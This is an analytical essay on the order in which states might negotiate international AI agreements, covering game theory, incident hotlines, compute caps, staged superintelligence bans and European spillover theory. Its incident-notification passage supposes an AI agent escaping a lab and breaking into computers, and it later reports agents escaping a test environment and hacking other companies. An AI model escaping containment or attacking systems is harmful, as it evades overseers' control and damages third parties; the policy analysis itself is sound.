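# Easy Agreements First: The Order in Which States Might Negotiate International AI Agreements

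## Coordination problems, collaboration problems and the argument for easy agreements first

Rival states could agree on what counts as an "artificial intelligence (AI) incident", how laboratories should test new models, how to warn one another when a system does damage, or how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Sequencing means choosing the order in which to negotiate these subjects. Many diplomats and researchers favour starting now with easy subjects, such as shared terms, standards and warning channels, and leaving harder ones, such as binding limits on development, until the governments trust each other more. Critics fear that states will make the easy agreements instead of the hard ones.

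An agreement is easy if each state already wants to do what the others do, or if it requires little of its parties. A hard agreement requires states to give up something they would otherwise do, such as training a model above a certain size. The usual measure of the difference is depth, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. An agreement that every party already obeys has no depth, regardless of how many governments sign it.

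### Two games that differ in one number

Game theory gives a sharper account of what makes an agreement easy. Camerer and Knez (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, set two small games side by side. In each, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. The cells give the row player's payoff and then the column player's. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

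| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| Row defects | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

And this is the coordination game:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Row defects | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two games differ only in the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, which is 8 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the coordination game. The payoff for mutual cooperation is 5 in both.

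Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. In the coordination game, cooperating yields 5p on average and defecting always yields 2, so the player does better by cooperating if p is above 40%. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields 8p + 2(1 − p) on average, which exceeds the 5p from cooperating by 2 + p. Defecting is therefore better whatever p is, and its advantage grows with p. Enough confidence in a partner makes cooperation worthwhile in the coordination game, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it slightly increases the gain from cheating. This complicates the argument that early agreements help by building trust.

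Many real cases fall between the two tables. If t is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator and the other payoffs stay the same, cooperation pays when p exceeds 2/(7 − t). The threshold is 40% when t is 2 and 67% when t is 4, and once t reaches 5 no degree of confidence is enough. Mutual defection is stable in the coordination game too, because a player who expects the other to defect does best to defect as well. Two states that doubt each other can therefore keep defecting and receive only 2 each.

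Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, brought the distinction into the study of international institutions. Parties in a prisoner's dilemma have to collaborate, which takes formal rules and some way to monitor cheating and secure compliance. If they only have to coordinate, a convention is enough, and it enforces itself because a state that departs from it immediately hurts itself. In Stein's book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), the examples of coordination include a common railway gauge in Western Europe and English as the shared language of air traffic control. The main example of collaboration is the American and Soviet agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had to define cheating and make it observable. Duncan Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, extended the comparison and showed that the two problems have different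 consequences for how institutions form, how stable they are and how well they adapt.

States also meet more than once, which softens the contrast between coordination and collaboration problems. If a state caught cheating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma loses its partner's cooperation for good, cheating yields 8 once and 2 in every later round, while compliance yields a steady 5. If each round counts for a fraction d of the one before it, compliance is worthwhile as long as d is at least 0.5. If the cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, d has to be at least 0.71. Monitoring that detects cheating quickly therefore lets less patient states keep an agreement. Camerer and Knez point out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma comes to have the payoff structure of a coordination game. Steady cooperation and steady defection are both possible, and each player has to work out which one the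 other expects. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that practice on easy problems could help with hard ones. Stein doubted that states often meet the conditions for such cooperation, because a state can cease to exist, so its leaders cannot treat the game as endless, and because the stakes are so high that fear of exploitation usually prevails.

### Whose standard wins

In the coordination table, both sides like the same outcome best and need only reassurance about each other. Stein calls this an assurance game and treats it separately, with extradition treaties as the example. But in much coordination between states, several outcomes are acceptable and the states need to settle on one. Sometimes nobody minds which one. Drivers, for example, do not care whether everyone keeps left or right as long as everyone does the same, so an arbitrary convention is enough.

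At a crossroads, by contrast, both drivers want to avoid a collision and neither wants to wait. A rule can favour the driver on the right, so each driver sometimes goes first. It can also favour Cadillacs over Volkswagens, which Stein calls "coordination for the powerful". In *Global Communications and National Power*, Stephen Krasner (1991) found that the distribution of power among states largely determined how they settled such disputes over global communications. An agreement of this kind may take years to reach, but it needs little policing afterwards because a state that breaks with a shared standard generally does so openly, to press for a different one.

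AI standards will often be of this kind, because a government whose firms already follow a standard saves the cost of changing if the rest of the world adopts it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a precedent from telecommunications. World Trade Organization rules call for countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Chinese actors have pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union and then used the trade rules as cover for imposing them on foreign companies. Bucknall and colleagues regard this as an exception in a system that mostly works.

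Standards are also not always easy to agree on. In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal distinguish standards that solve coordination problems from those that address a prisoner's dilemma, such as limits on cross-border pollution. An issue can change from one type to the other. Countries once divided up radio frequencies with little trouble by claiming whichever were free. Stein recounts that as the band filled up, some latecomers came to prefer jamming an occupied frequency to staying off the air, and they asked for planned allocation to replace the old convention.

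Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting issues into coordination problems and collaboration problems, because almost every agreement begins with bargaining over which of many possible texts to adopt, and most then raise a problem of enforcement. Arms treaties and trade deals both have these two phases. Governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating, which makes enforcement easier. But they also expect to live with the terms for longer, which gives them more reason to hold out for good ones. An early agreement that makes a relationship durable could therefore make a later limit easier to enforce but slower to negotiate.

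The objection is a good one, but the distinction still holds in a more useful form. For any proposed agreement, one can assess separately how much the parties will disagree over the terms and how much each could gain by breaking them.

### Sorting the AI issues

| Issue | Quarrel over terms | Gain from cheating | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Small, until a definition carries duties | Almost none | Coordination |
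| Evaluation protocols | Moderate | Small for a written method, larger for joint tests | Mostly coordination |
| Incident notification | Moderate | Varies with the incident | Mixed |
| Training limits | Large | Large, if leaders value a lead | Collaboration |

Agreeing on terminology comes closest to a pure coordination problem. Two governments that mean different things by "AI incident" cannot compare their records, and neither gains from keeping its own definition. Bucknall and colleagues think that a common definition could let national monitoring systems work together. States start to disagree when a definition has consequences. If the label "frontier model" triggered inspections, each state would want a wording that covered the other's laboratories. Negotiators can avoid that dispute by using vague wording, but states can then interpret it differently. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024)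 note in *Global AI governance* that all members of the G20 group of large economies endorse fairness in AI, but that the European Union has put this principle into practice by banning facial recognition technologies, while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity.

States can cooperate on evaluations, the methods researchers use to measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves, by agreeing on shared protocols or by running tests together. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical safety work by asking whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or create an opening for sabotage. They found that shared protocols carried less risk than joint evaluations, because protocols mostly codify what all parties already know. Testing a model's upper limits requires elicitation techniques, which draw out its best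 performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own systems. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, began as an elicitation prompt and later became part of how some reasoning models work. Tests of cyberattack skills can also reveal national secrets, though tests for false or biased content rarely do. Agreeing on a test also doesn't ensure that states run it honestly. A state that promised to report results for its strongest model could test a weaker one, and the shared protocol would not expose the substitution.

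Only part of an incident notification agreement is easy. The contact point, the hours, the language and the message format are matching problems. The promise to send the message is harder, because a report can embarrass the government that sends it and reveal what a secret system can do or where its security failed. A state would often like to receive its rival's reports while keeping its own incidents quiet. The strength of that temptation depends on the incident. If an AI agent escapes from a laboratory and starts breaking into computers in the rival country, silence is dangerous because the rival may take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The payoff for withholding is therefore low, and the case resembles the coordination game. If a secret military model fails in a way that harms nobody abroad, silence does the state no harm and disclosure may do it a good deal, so the case is close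 to the prisoner's dilemma. In an intermediate case, with t at 4, for example, a government would report only if it were at least two-thirds sure that its counterpart would do the same. How much of the agreement is easy therefore depends on the terms that, as Bucknall and colleagues note, any reporting standard has to specify: which incidents require a report, what information goes into it and who receives it.

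Training limits are the usual example of a collaboration problem. Roberts and colleagues observe that states treat AI as a source of economic and military advantage. On that view, each state does best if it keeps training while the other stops. The states would also have to bargain over where to set the cap, and the leading state and the one behind it would probably disagree.

This classification depends on what leaders believe, however, and their beliefs can change. If a government is convinced that no one, including the developer, could control a model above some threshold, it sees nothing to gain from building one alone. It then prefers mutual restraint to defecting, and the problem becomes one of assurance. A government that would rather race than have both sides stop is in a third position, which game theorists call deadlock. No order of negotiation will produce a limit until that government's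 preferences change.

### The argument and its five premises

With these distinctions in hand, the case for easy agreements first comes down to five premises.

1. *Separability*: states can settle the easy issues apart from the hard ones.
2. *Product*: settling them yields trust, information, working machinery or supporters.
3. *Carry-over*: what they yield helps with the hard issue.
4. *Demand*: the wish for a hard agreement survives the easy one.
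5. *Time*: the steps finish before the world needs the limits.

If all five premises hold, starting with the easy issues should make a hard agreement more likely. Supporters seldom state the full argument, and people often treat a defence of one premise as a defence of the whole.

The evidence is mixed on whether states can keep AI cooperation separate from their other disputes. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese researchers became the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers in 2017 and remained so even as the two governments did much less together on AI. But scientists can publish together without their governments agreeing on anything else, while governments bring their other disputes into negotiations. Roberts and colleagues recount that at the first United Nations Security Council meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said American export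 controls undermined the prospects for cooperation on AI governance. Negotiations on narrow subjects may avoid some of these disputes. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends separate regimes for discrete problems, particularly in armed conflict, partly on the ground that a specific problem narrows the range over which states have to bargain.

An agreement that few states put into practice produces little information and few officials whose jobs depend on it. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. When Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice, and the others faced no penalty.

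The idea of carry-over dates back at least to 1964, when the sociologist Peter Blau described how exchange relationships grow from minor transactions, where little trust is at stake, into risky ones. The payoff tables give a reason for caution, because a state that keeps a coordination agreement is doing what suits it anyway and may behave quite differently when it could gain by cheating. Shared tools and procedures might carry over better than trust. Bucknall and colleagues consider joint research on verification, meaning technical ways to check claims such as how much computing power a training run used, to be among the less risky areas for rivals to work on together. This research would be directly useful for a training limit because it would shorten the time that cheating goes unnoticed. It still has risks, since inspectors may learn about a data centre's security and a partner could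 hide a back door in a jointly built tool.

Critics worry most about the premise that demand for a hard agreement will survive an easy one. Leaders who can point to a signed text may feel less pressure to attempt anything harder, so the easy agreement could crowd out the hard one. Even a sequence that works as its supporters hope could still finish too late. Roberts and colleagues raise this concern about the Council of Europe, because states have historically been slow to ratify its conventions and AI is developing quickly.

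The consequences depend on which premise fails. If the easy issues cannot be separated from the hard ones, states never reach the easy agreement. If that agreement produces nothing that carries over to later negotiations, it does not help states agree on limits, although a common vocabulary for incidents would still be useful in itself. If the agreement satisfies the demand for action, it does harm, and it can also do harm by taking up months in which governments might have negotiated limits.

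### The alternatives

How much any of this matters depends on what negotiators would do instead. They could negotiate limits first and leave terms and channels until later. That order does not rely on carry-over, and it puts political attention on the hardest problem while attention lasts, but the parties would be trying to solve a prisoner's dilemma without agreed definitions or tested means of verification. They could also work on both in parallel, with technical groups drafting terms while political envoys discuss limits. This saves time but needs more staff, and a crisis in the political talks may still halt the technical ones. Or they could use linkage, which combines all the issues in one package so that parties can trade concessions on one issue for gains on another. Negotiators can offer easy items in exchange for concessions on harder ones, which they can no longer do once those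 items have been settled separately. However, a hotline both sides want may have to wait for a training limit that they cannot agree on.

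## Who proposes what order for AI agreements

Diplomats, researchers and staff at AI companies have proposed most of these orders for AI. Their proposals overlap. A hotline, for example, appears even in a draft treaty whose main purpose is to ban large training runs. They disagree about what should come first and what would move states from coordination problems to collaboration problems.

### Easy agreements first

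In 2023 the AI company OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as hotlines or notice of military exercises, that reduce misunderstanding and surprise without limiting weapons or capabilities. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the measures that participants chose for AI: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published documentation of what models can do, watermarks that reveal where content came from, joint exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. Governments or companies could carry them out.

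Shoker and colleagues point out that misread signals have often led to military escalation that neither side wanted. Voluntary measures are easier to negotiate than treaties and can attract governments that would not stake their credibility on a formal text. They can also "start small" and build into formal rules, which is the premise of carry-over. Shoker and colleagues recognise that states rarely limit their own capabilities without guarantees about their adversaries. But they consider safety and performance separate lines of research, so rivals could share their safety work and keep the rest to themselves. Sharing in this way works better for watermarks than for evaluations, which can require the elicitation techniques that Bucknall and colleagues warned about. Shoker and colleagues also see an advantage in how easily states can discard such measures. That makes joining less risky, but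 a limit on training would need to be hard to leave.

In July 2026, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation, republished a more specific programme from Forbes. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) starts from four dangers that worry governments of all kinds: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. States would agree on this list and on a threshold for deciding which models need extra scrutiny. Developers would test those models before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

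Governments have already written similar rules at home. South Korea's rules and a Chinese standards framework both refer to models trained with roughly 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training. California and New York have laws on incident reporting. But a company that tells California about a theft of its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, reveals nothing to China. An international rule could require the United States to tell China about the theft, and the temptation to stay silent would be much greater. Testing similarly becomes a collaboration problem when a failed test obliges a government to hold back a model that its rival would release. The article leaves open what should happen after a failed test.

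The article argues from history that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they started with practical risk reduction and added the rest later. These are fair precedents for shared tests and reports but weak ones for a training limit, because an air force loses little when airliners follow common rules, and nuclear safety standards do not cap anyone's arsenal.

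Other supporters of early agreements put more weight on regular contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly, after a September summit that produced no formal AI agreement. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, had already held informal meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. Kelly and Beall, in *Ahead of Beijing*, say these meetings lay the groundwork for serious dialogue and insist that working together on risks neither country can manage alone "is not a concession". That is true only if both governments fear losing control of AI more than they fear falling behind, because a government that fears falling behind more would be making a concession by promising restraint.

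In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modeled on an existing forum where the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in attending. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents, so they may have to agree on terms before a hotline can be useful.

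Some supporters of talks have modest aims. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think the United States and China are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss. The columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, rejects a package deal. She wants each side to see enough of the other's fears, and its response to them, that suspicion does not become an excuse for reckless acceleration. An early agreement with this aim can succeed even if no limit follows.

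Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, also wants to begin with what every state can accept, but treats the gravest risk as the easiest subject to agree on. Governments that disagree about civil liberties or workers' interests all want to avoid an AI system that destroys civilisation. A "level zero" treaty would set up oversight of the most advanced AI, basic safety requirements and a crisis response, and would leave out human rights and constitutional values. Members could add optional protocols on other subjects later. Bayer reasons partly that compromise seems to require little sacrifice while the danger is distant. As the danger comes closer, restraint means giving up more capability, although leaders may also want restraint more.

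Bayer's scheme also includes enforcement. Providers would register the interfaces through which other software uses advanced models, and authorities could suspend access for anyone who broke the rules. This raises a collaboration problem early, because a company or state could gain by running an unregistered interface. Bayer concludes that if states cannot agree even at level zero, some of them must be planning to use advanced AI against their adversaries. This doesn't follow, because states that want to cooperate can still fail to agree if they doubt each other.

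### Limits as the core of the agreement

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed starting with a limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and rules for those above 10^21. States would also set up a hotline, prepare to halt dangerous training in an emergency, and declare where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips. They would promise to negotiate in good faith on independent investigators and an international enforcement agency. Miotti argues that companies know the danger and will probably keep racing until national or international rules stop them.

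The treaty would face a collaboration problem as soon as it entered into force, before its main enforcement body existed. In the meantime, each state would have to rely on the other's declarations and its own intelligence services. This is a serious weakness because slow detection makes cheating more attractive.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a limit on AI development that applies only when there is evidence of danger. It proposes that governments first act without a treaty, by requiring audits of AI companies' security and management, obliging cloud providers to check who rents their computers, and setting up incident reporting. A later treaty, with the United States and China among its members, would require audits of every model above a compute threshold. If AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI, found an unacceptable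 risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause.

This may be easier to sign than a fixed cap, because a government that thinks its own models will pass expects to lose little. The difficulty would start when a model first failed an audit. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations are immature and quote the UK's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report that institutes may get the deepest access only to models developed in their own countries. An American institute would then decide whether an American company had to stop, and China would have to accept its verdict. A state that wanted to keep training would gain from a lenient institute, so states would still face a collaboration problem, now over the audit.

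Scholefield and colleagues hope that incident reports will build support for a treaty, because they suspect that the public and politicians may respond only to concrete harm. An easy agreement on reporting would then increase demand for a hard one rather than crowd it out. Events in July 2026 fit this idea. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading advocate of fast development, later said that the industry might have to pace development. This is only one case, and an executive's remark is much weaker than a government's commitment.

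Scholefield and colleagues also review framework conventions, a route between a treaty and a set of voluntary principles. A framework convention, such as the UN climate convention, sets out general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour one for AI, but they would list the possible protocols in the original text and set a timetable for negotiating each. Their version addresses a risk in any sequence that begins with easy agreements, which is that states are not obliged to join the next negotiation.

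### A ban on superintelligence, in six stages

The most detailed plan for limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that nobody build AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do so safely. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. States would also prohibit some AI research, because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips.

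Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait. Nobody can reliably predict when training will produce a dangerous model, and once one exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which takes more invasive monitoring. Chips also spread, and governments may build secret data centres. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen to about a third each year. Sixteen H100 chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, but after two more years of such progress, they could produce an equally capable model with a ninth of the computation, in about 81 days. Inspectors would have to find smaller clusters while diplomats were still building trust.

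This is an argument against delay, and it bears on the premise of time. It is not an attack on easy agreements as such, since Scher and colleagues include hotlines and work with China on evaluation standards among the measures that governments could begin at once. In an appendix they describe how negotiations might build up to the full agreement. They call the sequence a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", although they also defend staging in general, because it resembles the history of arms control and lets governments act before they are willing to sign the full text. The stages are:

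1. **Initial transparency.** The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments share information about AI developments, begin tracking chips, start research on verification and open talks with other interested governments.
2. **Regular disclosure.** Senior officials set up secure channels. Each year the two governments confidentially describe their most consequential systems, including the hardware that runs them and the location and capacity of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. They also give notice of major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Other countries begin voluntary disclosures.
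3. **Negotiated limits.** The United States and China lead negotiations on the training ban, the consolidation and monitoring of chips, and the research restrictions. They test methods for checking how chips are used.
4. **Entry into operation.** Governments put the full agreement into effect.
5. **Preparation.** Researchers and governments use the time to work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and on misuse, economic disruption and concentration of power.
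6. **Superintelligence.** The world puts those solutions into practice and keeps the safety and coordination arrangements in place.

Limits on training come in the third stage, but some of the earlier steps are also hard. A promise not to attack infrastructure requires restraint, and a breach may be difficult to prove. A state that gives advance notice of its training runs shows its rivals who is ahead. A government that expected to cheat later could still give notice of some runs and conceal the most important one. Even if the talks stopped after the early stages, the chip records and tested verification methods would still shorten any later negotiation over limits.

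The scenario has no dates. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take more substantial steps as political will increases, and they expect leaders who understand the danger to supply it. Among such leaders, training limits would be an assurance problem, in which each party would comply if confident that the others would too. Inspections would still matter, because parties might fear that their rivals did not see the danger the same way.

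Compute thresholds play quite different roles in these proposals:

| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 | Regulation |
| | 10^24 | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| | 10^24 | Ban |
| Scholefield and colleagues | For safety institutes to set | Audits, and a pause if they find unacceptable risk |
| GCSP article | 10^26 to 10^27 | Extra scrutiny |

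The lowest figure in the GCSP article's range is a hundred times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much compute as that ceiling allows. Negotiators could therefore solve the coordination problem of how to measure training compute and still not agree on what a state should do with the measurement.

### Tools first

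*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, calls for governments to have the means to slow AI before they decide whether to do so. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories fear that once AI automates AI research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is also under pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare mechanisms for future coordination, not to change the pace now.

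Such tools could include chips that reveal their location and what kind of work they are doing, which Scher and colleagues also want governments to develop. Building the tools is closer to a coordination problem than using them is, although joint work can expose secrets. The collaboration problem begins when governments choose a pace and switch the tools on. A government can pay for research on verification without agreeing that a limit is desirable, and faster detection would make any limit easier to enforce. But better tools won't change the minds of leaders who would rather race than have everyone stop.

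John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said another reason for signing was that the letter helps create "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary, so that people in the industry know others see the problem too. This helps if each company is willing to slow down but doubts that the others are. It helps less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company would be better off continuing even if the others slowed down.

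### Companies and democracies before rivals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, orders the steps by who takes part. The first step is to give outside evaluators employee-like access to each company so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei adds that the steps need not strictly follow this order.

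The second step already has a collaboration problem, since a company could gain by moving faster than its competitors. But the companies, unlike rival states, would be subject to courts and regulators. The plan is weakest where it moves from democracies to the rest of the world. Companies that slow down together use up some of their countries' lead, so without an agreement with China, how long they can slow down depends on the size of that lead. Their agreement could also produce evaluators and inspection methods that a global agreement would need.

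In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turns to legislation and Anthropic's own actions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei's September essay is the better guide to his view of the order of international steps.

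A September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) also proposes starting with companies. Its signatories want all the leading laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent third-party verification. They state that this would not replace action by states, the federal government or international bodies. Even so, a government could later cite the companies' framework as a reason not to legislate.

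### Chinese objections to separating the issues

Some Chinese statements suggest that even a safety dialogue may not be easy. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. This is commentary, not an official negotiating position, but it matches the complaint about American export controls that a Chinese delegate made at the UN Security Council in 2023. Chinese media also cover more practical ideas. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), for example, reports on a discussion at the Brookings Institution in Washington.

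Thorbecke proposes keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest so that neither side uses existential risks as leverage. This would protect a hotline from tariff disputes. But it would favor the United States, which could discuss safety while keeping its chip controls, whereas China could not offer safety concessions in exchange for loosening them. Linking the two issues might therefore be the only way to make a training limit attractive to Beijing, even if keeping them separate is the better way to get a hotline.

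### Which premises each position disputes

| Position | When training limits begin | Premise in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Easy agreements first (Shoker and colleagues, GCSP article) | No fixed point | None, but it depends heavily on carry-over |
| Immediate cap (Miotti) | When the treaty enters into force | Time, and the need for carry-over |
| Staged ban (Scher and colleagues) | After negotiations in the third stage | Time |
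| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | When an audit finds unacceptable risk | Demand, which they think is still too weak |
| Tools first (*Pacing the Frontier*) | When governments decide to use the tools | Product, which should be tools more than trust |
| Democracies first (Amodei) | Among companies in democratic countries | Carry-over from early agreements with rivals |
| Chinese state-linked warning (Thorbecke) | No proposal | Separability |

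The dispute over time is the hardest to settle by argument because it depends on how fast AI advances and how long governments take to trust each other. Supporters of easy agreements can reply to Miotti that proposing a cap nobody will sign saves no time. Scher and colleagues partly accept this, conceding that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. But this reply holds only if the early steps bring a cap closer, and the GCSP article gives no date or triggering event for moving on to limits.

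The camps also disagree about how early agreements would affect political demand for further ones. Critics fear that easy agreements will satisfy politicians, while Scholefield and colleagues expect incident reports to alarm them. Both could be right about different agreements, since leaders can celebrate a joint declaration of principles but would keep receiving bad news from a working reporting system.

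## Spillover from technical to political cooperation, and the European record

Political scientists developed the theory of spillover long before anyone proposed an AI agreement. It holds that cooperation in one sector creates pressure to cooperate in others, until governments that began with a technical subject are settling political ones. The theory came from studying Western Europe, where it has also been tested the longest.

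### Mitrany, Haas and their different ends

David Mitrany published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, when many writers hoped to prevent another world war by creating a federation of states or a stronger League of Nations. Mitrany thought governments would not give up their sovereignty all at once. His alternative, known as functionalism, was for them to set up separate international agencies for separate practical tasks, each with only the powers and membership its task required. A railway agency might cover a continent, and an aviation agency the whole world. As people came to rely on these agencies, borders and quarrels over them would matter less. Theiler (2022), in *International functionalism and democracy*, notes that Mitrany expected the agencies to replace the system of states and made no provision for democracy within them.

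Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, reworked the idea into neofunctionalism in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. According to Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues in *Transformations in World Politics* (2005), Haas made Mitrany's technocratic vision more political. In his version, interest groups within each country compete and form alliances, and international officials look for ways to reconcile them.

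Mitrany hoped to move away from organising the world by territory, and saw a European federation as a larger version of the same problem. Haas described a process that would end in a new political community "superimposed over the pre-existing ones". Supporters of easy AI agreements generally want neither. They hope that states which remain rivals will eventually accept one or two hard agreements. This is less ambitious than a political union, but it concerns military and economic power, where governments have been least willing to let cooperation spread.

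### Three ways for cooperation to spread

Functional spillover arises because sectors depend on each other. Governments integrate one sector, find that they cannot get the full benefit without acting in a related one, and extend their cooperation to it. Haas pointed to transport, since a common market in coal and steel achieves little if each country's railways can make foreign coal expensive to move. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) give a later case in *Neofunctionalism*. Once European Union (EU) members wanted to abolish checks at their shared borders, each had to care whom the others let in, so they began to cooperate on visas, asylum and policing.

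Even when two sectors are linked, cooperation spills over from one to the other only if governments value the original goal and believe it will fail unless they go further. That belief can be stronger than the facts warrant. Niemann and Schmitter observe that Europe's internal borders had always been porous, so removing the checks may have changed less than officials assumed, but the officials acted on that assumption.

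For spillover to happen, governments must also either fail to foresee the next step or want the first one enough to risk it. In 1996 and 1997, several EU members saw advantages in letting the European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiate trade in services for the whole EU. They refused, partly because they expected the Commission to use the new power to open services markets inside Europe. Openly presenting an AI hotline as a first step toward training limits would similarly give a government that opposes the limits a reason to refuse the hotline.

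As cooperation covers more issues, the number of possible links between them grows quickly. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n issues, so four issues make six pairs and eight make 28. Niemann and Schmitter suggest that this growth may help explain why European integration sped up again in the 1980s. But a pair creates pressure only if one agreement works badly without the other.

Political spillover depends on companies, unions and parties changing what they ask for. When international institutions start to decide questions these groups care about, they lobby those institutions. If they have gained from integration, they also press their own governments for more of it. This is more likely when the gains are large and easy to see, and when the groups have had years to learn how the institutions work. In the 1980s, the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of heads of large companies,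 campaigned for a single market because one set of rules would clearly suit its members better than twelve. Few groups took much interest in the later dispute over services, where the rules were obscure and the stakes looked modest.

Working together may also change officials' habits. Leon Lindberg, the other leading early neofunctionalist, noticed that European committees brought thousands of civil servants from different countries into frequent contact, and he expected these officials to get used to solving problems together. Niemann and Schmitter say that this process takes time and suffers if members of a committee distrust an important colleague, if the issue becomes a public controversy, or if ministries at home push back. Negotiators on a technical subject also need enough expertise to discuss it.

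Cultivated spillover requires an international body with its own staff and agenda. Haas thought that governments bargaining alone tend to settle for whatever the most reluctant of them will accept. A body such as the European Commission can arrange exchanges across related fields, so that each government feels it has gained something for what it gave up. It can also time its proposals well, recruit allies among interest groups and argue that its preferred next step follows from the last one. To succeed, the Commission has to be united and avoid asking for too much, and it does best with a powerful member state behind it.

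### Hoffmann's objection and Haas's retreat

Stanley Hoffmann (1966) argued in *Obstinate or Obsolete* that this process would work only for economics. In his view, governments will accept an occasional economic loss if they expect to come out ahead overall. They will not accept a loss on a vital issue such as defence, because gains on lesser issues cannot make up for it. On such issues they prefer a risk they control to the risk of an untested common policy. Scholars usually describe this as a contrast between "low politics", meaning trade and welfare, and "high politics", meaning security and diplomacy, though Hoffmann's own terms were "welfare" and "high politics".

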